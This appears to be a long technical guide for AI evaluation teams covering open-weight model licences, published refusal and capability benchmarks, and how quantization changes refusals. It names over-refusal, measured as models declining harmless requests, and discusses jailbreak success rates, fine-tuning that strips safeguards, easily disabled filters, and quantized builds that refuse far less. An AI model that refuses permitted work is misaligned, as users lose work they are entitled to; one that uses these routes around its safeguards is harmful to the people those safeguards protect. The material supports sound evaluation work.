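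Limits by size rarely affect a university or small institute, though they could affect an evaluation team inside a very large company. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a separate licence only if the products of the user and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before release. Restrictions on where the user is based affect more people. Meta withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so a European team can't assume it may download either one.

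Some developers put their files behind a gate, where users must log in, accept the terms and sometimes wait for approval. The gate records who accepted which terms. Other people may upload copies without the gate, but the terms still apply to those copies. Google, for example, defines Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from".

### When a provider runs the model

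An evaluator who uses an endpoint receives no copy of the weights, so the MIT licence's requirement to keep notices in copies hardly matters. The provider's terms matter more, and they apply even if the model's licence is permissive. Databricks, for example, has separate terms for the Kimi models it hosts. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of those terms, its main agreement or its documentation. A few thousand harmful prompts in one afternoon can look like abuse to the provider. A suspension halfway through the evaluation window would leave the team with incomplete results, so it is worth writing to the provider before the first run.

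The developer's terms may still apply when a team uses a model through an endpoint. Google's terms cover anyone who uses Gemma "via any Hosted Service", so the prohibited uses still apply to an older Gemma rented from a third party. Most of the obligations in Kimi K3's licence fall on the provider. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold. Willison counted seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter when the weights came out. Any of them without an agreement might have to withdraw its endpoint, so a provider that Moonshot has certified is a safer choice. OpenRouter itself is probably exempt, because the clause excludes companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

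### How licences change down a lineage

Laufer and colleagues measured how often a child model has a different licence from its parent, using metadata from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They read both the licence and the parent from the tags. Of 320,065 parent–child pairs, 14.98%, or about 48,000, had different licences. They also checked which direction of change was more common between each pair of licences, and arranged the 20 most common licences in an order that accounted for 84% of all changes. Gemma and two Llama licences came at the start, and mostly permissive or copyleft licences came towards the end. (A copyleft licence requires derivatives to keep the same or compatible terms.) When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains the restrictions that Google requires people to pass on.

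Not every licence change is a breach. A developer may add Apache's conditions to an MIT model, and an uploader who chose the wrong tag may still have included the right licence file. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action, but carelessness would produce the same pattern of tags.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models to the software that uses them. Their data cover 1.6 million models and about 140,000 GitHub projects. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing their names, then parsed the code to confirm that it called the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They identified the projects' licences with the scanner ScanCode and used a table of compatibility rules to flag conflicts. In 128,568 of the 362,424 links between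 a model and a project's licence (35.5%), the project dropped restrictive terms in violation of those rules. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model whose licence was written for machine learning, usually with use restrictions.

The 35.5% depends heavily on those rules. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two other compatibility tables, which have few rules for AI licences, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. Their own table assumes that an application must include the model's original terms, which is reasonable if the application ships the weights. But many programs contain only the model's name and download the files when someone runs them. The programmer has then shared some code but no copy of the model, and may license that code as they like. The audit is therefore better evidence that people lose track of the terms than that a third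 of them break the law.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that more than half of the licence fields in their Hugging Face data were empty. They trained a classifier to predict the missing entries from configuration files and tags. Filling the gaps raised the share of incompatible licence patterns only from 34.8% to 36.8%, so unlabelled models seem to have incompatible licences about as often as labelled ones. A reviewer can't treat a predicted licence as permission, because it only estimates which label the uploader would have chosen.

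### A chain with a misleading label

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma 3 27B and uploads the result labelled "Apache 2.0". Someone else converts it to 4 bits and uploads that copy with no licence file and an empty licence field. An evaluation team wants the 4-bit copy because it fits on one graphics card.

The reviewer confirms the parent model by comparing weights, then checks the parent's licence. Gemma 3 comes under Google's custom terms, which define any modification as a derivative. The fine-tuner may attach extra terms to the derivative only if they don't conflict with Google's. An Apache 2.0 label conflicts if it applies to the whole model, because Apache 2.0 permits uses that Google forbids. At most, the label can cover the fine-tuner's own contribution, since the fine-tuner can't grant rights that belong to Google.

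Rounding the weights to 4 bits is another modification, so Google's terms also apply to the 4-bit copy. The missing licence file gives the team no additional rights. The uploader just left out the agreement and the notice that Google requires. If the uploader had kept the fine-tune's incorrect label, the same terms would apply, but the label could falsely reassure the reviewer.

A careful reviewer would assume that the Gemma terms and the Prohibited Use Policy cover the whole model, and that Apache's notice conditions cover the fine-tuner's part. The team can run capability tests and publish the scores, but it should get permission before any jailbreak test. If it republishes the copy, it has to restore what the uploader left out, including Google's agreement, the notice, the use restrictions and a statement of what changed.

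If the base were Gemma 4, the Apache label would have been correct from the start, and the last uploader's only mistake would be leaving out the paperwork. The final copy could carry the same label in both cases.

The fine-tuner may also have a private agreement with the base model's developer, which outsiders can't learn about from any licence file. A dispute of this kind became public in March 2026.

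### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and did not name a base model. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that shows what an application sends over the network. The model identifier in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317", and Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with further reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous Composer model, and soon blocked it again.

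Cursor confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor’s Composer 2 started from Kimi* reports that Robinson also said the use was consistent with Kimi's licence.

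That licence was again the modified MIT text. The K2.5 clause, as quoted in a Hacker News comment, has the same thresholds as K2's and requires the interface to display the name "Kimi K2.5". The revenue threshold is $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. VentureBeat, which put Cursor's valuation at $29.3 billion, wrote that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The statement answers the charge that Cursor took the model without permission but does not mention the display condition. The partnership may have replaced that condition, or Moonshot may have chosen not to insist on it. Unlike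 the K2 clause, the K3 licence, published four months after the statement, expressly exempts use through certified inference partners from the display rule.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 and published the training recipe in a paper. Whatever terms Moonshot agreed with Fireworks and Cursor cover only those companies, so an evaluator who wants to build on Kimi is bound by the public licence.

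### Could a developer enforce the terms?

The law here is unsettled. Wintersgill and colleagues, cited by Jewitt and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed legal experts about software licences. The experts described a grey area, partly because the terms are ambiguous and there are few clear court rulings. There is also a more basic doubt about whether anyone can own model weights.

A developer would probably argue from copyright first. If copyright protects the weights, copying them requires permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. Anyone who ignores those conditions is copying without permission, even if they never agreed to the licence. To show that copyright does protect the weights, the developer could point to the human choices behind the data, the design and the training. Most repositories also contain code and documentation, which copyright can protect more straightforwardly.

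The opposing argument is that copyright protects human expression, and nobody wrote the weights, because an automated process set them to reduce an error score. If a court accepted this, the developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "accept" at a gate clearly agreed, but the team with the 4-bit copy in the example never dealt with Google. Google's terms treat use itself as acceptance, though American courts have generally asked whether the user knew of the terms or should have known. The review therefore slightly weakens the team's position, because a team that has traced the model to Gemma and read Google's terms can hardly claim not to have known about them.

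An evaluator has little to gain from relying on the argument that weights have no author, even though it seems strong and may well succeed where no contract exists. A developer can ask a hosting site to remove a repository, and a provider can close an account, without waiting for a court. Most evaluation work fits within the published terms, and writing to the developer about the few tests that do not is easier than a dispute.

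### What to store

The reviewer should save the full licence text at the version reviewed, together with the date and the model's exact revision. The text behind a link can change, and a team that saved only the link could not show which version it had accepted. Willison (2024) noted in *Gemma* that when the model was first released in February 2024, its terms required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". A team that kept its copy fixed for an evaluation would arguably have been in breach. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), dated 1 April, less than six weeks later, no longer includes the clause.

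The same applies to every upstream licence and to any policy that a licence incorporates. Google reserves the right to update its Prohibited Use Policy separately, so the date on the main terms does not show which list of forbidden uses was in force. The file should also contain any written permission and, for a hosted model, the provider's terms. For the 4-bit copy in the example, the file should contain the Gemma terms, the use policy, the fine-tune's Apache text, and a dated note that the last repository had no licence.

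## Published refusal and capability measurements, and how far to rely on them

Before an evaluation, the published measurements that matter most are how often a model refuses requests and how well it does the tasks it accepts. Developers, government institutes and private testers report both, usually as single percentages that depend heavily on how they ran the test.

### How a refusal test works

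The tester starts with a set of requests, mostly harmful ones that a developer would want the model to decline. The tester puts each request into the model's chat template, with or without a system prompt, and chooses the temperature and the number of replies to collect. A judge then labels each reply. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or another language model with written instructions.

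The labels give three common measures:

refusal rate = harmful requests declined / harmful requests sent

attack success rate = requests that produced harmful content / requests sent with a jailbreak

over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined / harmless requests sent

A refusal rate should be read together with an over-refusal rate, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate and be useless. Scale AI explains that FORTRESS, a test of risks to national security and public safety, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one for this reason. The results in Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* show how far models can differ. Each model gets one score for the harmful prompts and one for the harmless prompts, both from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

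| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

These models are old now, and only DeepSeek-R1 has open weights. R1 refused so rarely that an evaluator could have measured dangerous skills with little trouble, but would have had few refusals to examine in a study of how they break down under pressure.

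Some testers combine refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) averages the two, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted double, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%. Only the first would be a nuisance in a capability test, so a reviewer needs the separate rates.

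### The common prompt sets

AdvBench (2023) contains about 500 short harmful instructions and a similar number of harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model produce. Many of the instructions are similar, and they are blunt enough that a model can learn to spot them by their wording.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 come with a supporting text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 involve an image. Two teams can report HarmBench scores after running different parts of it.

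SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and 20 ways of rewording them, including translation, slang and encoding. Its topics include legal and medical advice, which many developers allow, so a low refusal rate on those topics may reflect a developer's policy rather than a failure.

XSTest measures over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

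Prompt sets also overlap. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents 313 prompts in six categories that every major provider's policy forbids, and a tenth of them come from AdvBench. High refusal rates on both sets are therefore not fully independent evidence.

The age of the prompts is a larger problem. Ubicloud tested four models and found that three refused 96–99% of HarmBench prompts. It points out that these prompts have been public for years and that developers have optimised heavily against them. As a hosting company, Ubicloud has an interest in the subject, but OpenAI reports the same saturation on its own older prompts. A 98% refusal rate on a well-known set is weak evidence of how a model will handle requests its developer has never seen. Scale AI keeps some FORTRESS prompts private to avoid this problem.

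### How the judge changes the number

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It plainly declines 60, gives evasive or useless replies to 15, helps partly with 10 and helps fully with 15. The same replies give a compliance rate of 40% if a tester counts everything except refusals, 25% if the tester counts only replies with harmful content, and 15% if the tester counts only complete answers.

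The "empty jailbreaks" in StrongREJECT's title are attacks that get a model to respond but not to provide anything useful. Counting such responses as successes makes an attack look more effective than it is. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) avoided this problem in a study of open models and antisemitic content by scoring refusals, evasions and harmful content separately.

Programs that search for refusal phrases take little compute and always give the same label to the same reply. But they wrongly label an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal, and they miss refusals in unusual words. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, which cover 26 models, use such labels. The lab kept the models' raw replies, so anyone who distrusts the labels can regrade the replies. This makes the data more useful to a reviewer than a table of percentages.

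Language models usually make better judges, but even a good one can misstate the rate of a rare outcome. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones. The tester will then report 6.7% compliance when the true figure is 2%. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence that the judge was checked against human labels, preferably on replies from the model in question.

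A judge that works on one family of models may do worse on another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared candidate judges with human labels on a benchmark of misaligned behaviour. On replies from outside the model family that dominated the data, agreement fell by 0.043 to 0.290, depending on the judge. The benchmark doesn't test refusals, and its estimates are noisy because it has about 22 test items per behaviour. Still, a refusal judge that a developer tuned on its own models could plausibly have the same weakness.

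With reasoning models, the tester also has to decide whether the judge reads the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI did not directly optimize the chain of thought in its gpt-oss models, and warns that it can contain language that violates OpenAI's safety policies. A judge that reads only the final answer may record a clean refusal even when the chain of thought contains harmful text.

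### Refusals in a capability test

Safety studies measure the refusal rate itself, but in skill evaluations refusals distort the results, because most scoring scripts give a declined task zero.

Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 security tasks but declines 30 of the 100, regardless of difficulty. It will score about 49%, and a weaker model that solves 55 and declines none will rank above it. If the first model declined 90 tasks, its score would depend on the remaining ten, and the team would have to drop the model or the test.

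Government testers reduce refusals by removing safeguards where they can. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government institutes tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. These scores do not show what the public would get from those models, because the public versions keep the safeguards on.

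An evaluator without such access can at least count refusals separately from wrong answers, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss at the request of outside reviewers. Without a refusal count, a low published capability score on a sensitive subject could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it refused to answer.

### What a published number has to state

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is one of the fuller public records for an open-weight model. The table lists the conditions a reviewer needs to know for any published figure and shows how fully the card reports them for its refusal tests.

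| Condition | Why it matters | gpt-oss card |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Releases with similar names can refuse differently | Names two models, 120b and 20b |
| Precision | Rounding the weights may change replies | MXFP4, about 4.25 bits per weight, for over 90% of the weights |
| Chat template | A wrong template can weaken answers and refusals | OpenAI's own "harmony" format, with a guide |
| System prompt | A standing instruction can make a model stricter or looser | Default prompt for capability tests; not given for refusals |
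| Sampling and reasoning effort | Longer reasoning can change the answer | High effort for main capability scores; not given for refusals |
| Added filters | A filter's refusals look like the model's | Leaves extra safeguards to whoever deploys the model |
| Language | Safety training may be thinner outside English | Not given |
| Judge and label | These define what counts as compliance | Language models that apply OpenAI's policy; label "not_unsafe" |
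| Number of prompts | This sets the margin of error | Not given |
| Date | Prompt sets age and endpoints change | 5 August 2025 |

The precision entry is unusually helpful because OpenAI carried out the later stages of training with the weights already in the 4-bit format of the published files. With many other models, the developer measures a 16-bit build, but most people run a smaller one. A later section covers how quantization affects refusals.

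The label "not_unsafe" means that a reply did not break OpenAI's policy. Harmless or muddled answers pass as well as refusals, so a score of 98% does not mean that the model refused 98% of the requests. The card's section on default safety also has no test of over-refusal, so a reader can't tell how many harmless requests the models decline.

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models on two sets of disallowed requests. Both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on the older set, but OpenAI says recent models have saturated that set. The newer set uses longer conversations that are closer to real use. Both models tended to do much better than o4-mini on it, although the smaller one did worse than o4-mini on requests about illicit or violent acts.

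The card also reports a jailbreak test called StrongReject, in which OpenAI applied known jailbreaks to its own requests and marked the replies with its own graders. The scores aren't comparable with those from a team that runs StrongREJECT's 313 prompts with the grader supplied for them. According to the card, both gpt-oss models were generally worse than o4-mini at holding to a system message when a user tried to override it, which matters to an evaluator who plans to use a system prompt as a safeguard.

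### From a developer's service to the bare weights

A developer may measure refusals through its own programming interface (API), where the model is one part of a larger system. According to *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind the Scale AI test, developers often add filters that screen requests and replies. The weights do not include these filters. A developer may release them separately, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them.

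Suppose a developer's service declines 90 of 100 harmful requests. A filter stops 70 before they reach the model, and the model declines 20 of the remaining 30. Nobody has seen how the model would answer the 70, so the refusal rate of the bare weights could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. If the developer publishes only the total, a reviewer can't work out the lower limit.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to match how a motivated misuser would encounter each. This is sensible for comparing risks, but closed models' results also reflect their filters, so the ranking doesn't show which developer trained its model better to refuse.

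A provider that hosts an open-weight model may add its own filters, so an evaluator should use published figures measured under the same conditions as the planned evaluation. The team needs figures for the bare weights if it will run the files itself, or for the same endpoint if it will rent the model.

### What testers have found

Good evidence on open-weight models is scarce. In the RAND report *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly test these models with methods designed for closed ones. They propose evaluation approaches that fit the added risks of open release, and label four of them PE1 to PE4. Among 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026, they found one that met all four, while most met none. A family that fails this standard may still have ordinary refusal scores,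 but a reviewer should expect most records to have gaps.

Much of the independent evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It judged R1-0528 the most secure of the three, but under a common jailbreaking technique that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights locally.

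A gap of 86 points is far too large for a small sample or an erratic judge to explain. GPT-5 and Opus 4, two of the American models in the evaluation, have no public weights, so CAISI probably reached them through services whose filters, if any, could account for part of the gap. The announcement also served a political purpose, with the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Sceptics can best address that concern by repeating the test on the open weights. The result applies to models from 2025, and a reviewer should not assume it holds for DeepSeek V4.

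The language of the prompts can affect results as much as the choice of checkpoint. In its late-2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI calls this agreement censorship, but the score does not measure refusal. A model can avoid a subject by declining to answer or by repeating the official line, and only the second raises the score.

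The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive operations in a simulated network. They give no refusal rate, so the result can't be compared with the 94% for DeepSeek. An evaluator can still conclude that refusals are unlikely to spoil a security test on K3, and that the capability scores probably reflect skill.

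Those scores were well below those of the best closed models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they call the results preliminary. An evaluator who downloads the weights should repeat a few of the tasks before assuming that the released files behave like the hosted model.

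### Capability scores from developers and outsiders

Developers have a reason to report flattering results. The research group Epoch AI checked eight reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by running the models itself. Four of the eight models have open weights.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
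| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third-party score that the company endorsed. For each model, Epoch divided the gap by its standard error. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 points gives z = 2.8 / 2.8 = 1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

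This result suggests that the developers did not grossly exaggerate their scores, but the test could not have detected a small exaggeration. The standard error is 2.8 points, so a reported score has to be about 5.5 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. A developer that gained two or three points by reporting the best of several runs would pass. Epoch also checked only one benchmark and one model from each developer.

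A developer can also report every score correctly and still give a misleading picture through its choice of tests. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to rule out errors in its setup, which any evaluator can do. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap was wide on tests DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, where a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

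CAISI committed to its test suite before it saw the results, which protects against picking tests to suit a conclusion. But PortBench is CAISI's own and not public, so outsiders can't check whether it is fair to every model. CAISI also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and limits on length. Scores from one tester are therefore safer to compare with each other than with a developer's scores.

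Changing a model's settings can affect its score as much as switching to another model. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at low reasoning effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. The table in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking gives 71.2% for "gpt-oss", without a size or an effort level. That score could come from gpt-oss-120b at medium effort or from the smaller gpt-oss model at high effort, for which OpenAI reports 71.5%. The nine-point gap between CAISI's figure and OpenAI's headline 80.1% may therefore reflect a different model or setting rather than an inflated score. CAISI's separate account of its methods gives the details, which a reviewer would need before drawing any conclusion.

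### How much a small sample can tell

Many refusal results come from a few dozen prompts, often because somebody read every reply by hand. Suppose a model complies with 3 of 30 harmful requests, or 10%. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly with so few cases, and here it gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a proportion p from n prompts, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

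where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and n = 30, the centre is 0.145 and the half-width is 0.111, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 25.6%. The true rate could be a third of the published figure or two and a half times as high.

If a second model complies with 6 of 30 requests, its rate is twice as high, but its interval of 9.5% to 37.3% overlaps much of the first, so a reviewer could not say with any confidence which model refuses more. A model that complies with 30 of 300 requests has a narrower interval, from 7.1% to 13.9%. Even a model that complies with 0 of 30 could still have a true rate of up to 11.4%.

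Capability measurements need the same caution. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate is about 2% to 40%, so the result shows that K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often.

These intervals cover only chance variation. Their calculation treats the prompts as independent, but thirty prompts made from ten requests in three wordings each carry less information than thirty separate requests. It also treats the judge's labels as correct, so a published figure can have a narrow interval and still be wrong if the judge is poor.

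### Why prompting alone gives a lower bound

All the refusal figures above come from sending a model text and reading its reply. A company that hosts a closed model can limit most attackers to sending text. People who download open weights can also change them, and Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Apart from sampling and judging errors, a determined misuser could therefore expect at least the compliance rate measured on the original weights.

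Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the same point about tests that look only at inputs and outputs. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, produced the framework together, so here a developer accepts a limit on the kind of evidence that developers most often publish. They add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A refusal rate can therefore become outdated even when the person altering the model has no bad intentions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that no one is required to test these altered versions before people use them.

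To estimate the worst case, a tester also has to examine altered versions of a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a requirement for open-weight models. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b by making versions that no longer refused and training them to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It kept these versions private, and neither reached the level that its own framework classes as "High" capability. Outside experts sent 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent.

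METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, was one of the reviewers. It reviewed only the method, not the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's result is also an estimate for one attacker with the skills and budget that OpenAI assumed in 2025, and a better-equipped attacker might get further.

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Evaluators can rely on prompt-based figures that state their conditions when studying how a released model responds to ordinary users. To make claims about what malicious users could do with the weights, they need tests of altered versions, which they will not find for most open-weight models.

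## Quantization and whether measured results still hold

Third parties make many of the quantized copies that people run, often with a single command. These copies usually do ordinary tasks nearly as well as the original model, but they may not refuse the same requests. Researchers disagree about how often refusals change and whether the copies refuse more or less.

### Rounding a group of weights

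Developers typically publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a quantizer divides the weights into small groups and spreads 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group.

Take a group of four weights: −0.50, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.98. They span 1.48, and 16 levels have 15 gaps between them, so the step is s = 1.48 / 15 = 0.0987. For each weight w, the quantizer stores a level from 0 to 15,

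q = round((w − m) / s),

where m is the smallest weight in the group. When the model runs, the engine turns the level back into an approximate weight,

ŵ = m + q × s.

For the second weight, (0.12 + 0.50) / 0.0987 = 6.28, so the quantizer stores level 6. The engine reads this back as −0.50 + 6 × 0.0987, or about 0.092.

| Original weight | Stored level | Read back as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
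| 0.12 | 6 | 0.092 | −0.028 |
| 0.31 | 8 | 0.289 | −0.021 |
| 0.98 | 15 | 0.980 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.049 here. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and 0.12 is rounded to 0.121. With 2 bits there are only four levels, 0.49 apart, and 0.12 is rounded to −0.007, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign.

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the last weight were 3.98 instead of 0.98, the step would triple and 0.31 would come back as 0.40. Smaller groups limit this damage, but the engine needs a scale s and an offset m for every group, and these take up memory too. For 64 weights at 4 bits, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the cost is

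(64 × 4 + 16 + 16) / 64 = 288 / 64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

With groups of 32, each weight would take 5 bits. A model with 31 billion weights takes up 62 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 17 GB at 4.5.

### The common formats

Formats differ in how they space the levels and choose the rounded values. Some also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes from its input.

| Format | How it stores the weights |
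|---|---|
| FP8 | As 8-bit floating-point numbers, which have finer steps near zero. Engines often round the activations in the same way. |
| Q8_0 | As 8-bit levels in small groups, at about 8.5 bits per weight. |
| Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M | Mostly as 5-bit or 4-bit levels, with some matrices at higher precision. |
| Q2_K | Mostly as 2-bit levels. |
| AWQ | Usually as 4-bit levels. The quantizer runs sample texts through the model to find which inputs to each matrix tend to be large, and rescales the matching weights so that they lose less. |
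| GPTQ | Usually as 4-bit levels. The quantizer rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts those still to come, to offset the error on sample texts. |
| MXFP4 | As 4-bit floating-point numbers with one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, at 4.25 bits per weight. |

Quantization names that start with Q belong to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, an engine many people use on laptops. The number after the Q is only a rough guide to size. Kaya (2026) reports 5.00 bits per weight for the Q4_K_M builds in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*.

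A format name does not identify a build. AWQ and GPTQ use sample texts to calibrate the quantization, so two people who quantize the same checkpoint with different texts get different weights, and both may upload the result as "AWQ".

### Models released at low precision

Some developers round the weights themselves through quantization-aware training, which accounts for the rounding during training so that later weight updates can make up for the error. Moonshot AI used this method in the last stage of training Kimi K2 Thinking and released the model with 4-bit integer (INT4) weights. *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025), the page for NVIDIA's hosted copy, notes that all the benchmark results come from INT4.

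For a model like this, the INT4 build is the reference, and the published scores apply to it rather than to a 16-bit original. Expanding the files to 16 bits makes them larger but keeps the same rounded values, so the build with the most bits is not the original. Converting them to Q4_K_M rounds the values a second time, so the published scores don't apply to the result, even though both builds have roughly 4 bits per weight. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and their MXFP4 files.

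### Builds that keep their quality and refuse less

Teams that download a quantized copy often run a quick quality test and, if the scores hold up, assume the refusals have too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model came in several formats, giving 51 model-format combinations. Six of these were baselines, one per model, using the 16-bit build or, if that was missing, the most precise one available.

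Every build went through the same quality and safety tests. The quality tests scored how coherent replies were and how closely they resembled reference texts. The safety tests covered refusals of AdvBench requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Kadadekar then looked for builds whose quality was no more than 2 points below the baseline but whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points.

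Nine builds met both conditions, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

| Format | Builds | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals as labelled by the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
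| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its similarity to the reference texts rose by 8.5 points. Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to improve it, so the similarity score is probably a poor measure of quality here. A team that relied on that score would have approved the build. Two builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

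No quality score reliably predicted safety. In all 36 of Kadadekar's pairings of a quality score with a safety score, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest GGUF level that needs no special caution, though not as a guarantee. Q4_K_M changed refusals just as little, but one of its six builds failed a later cross-check.

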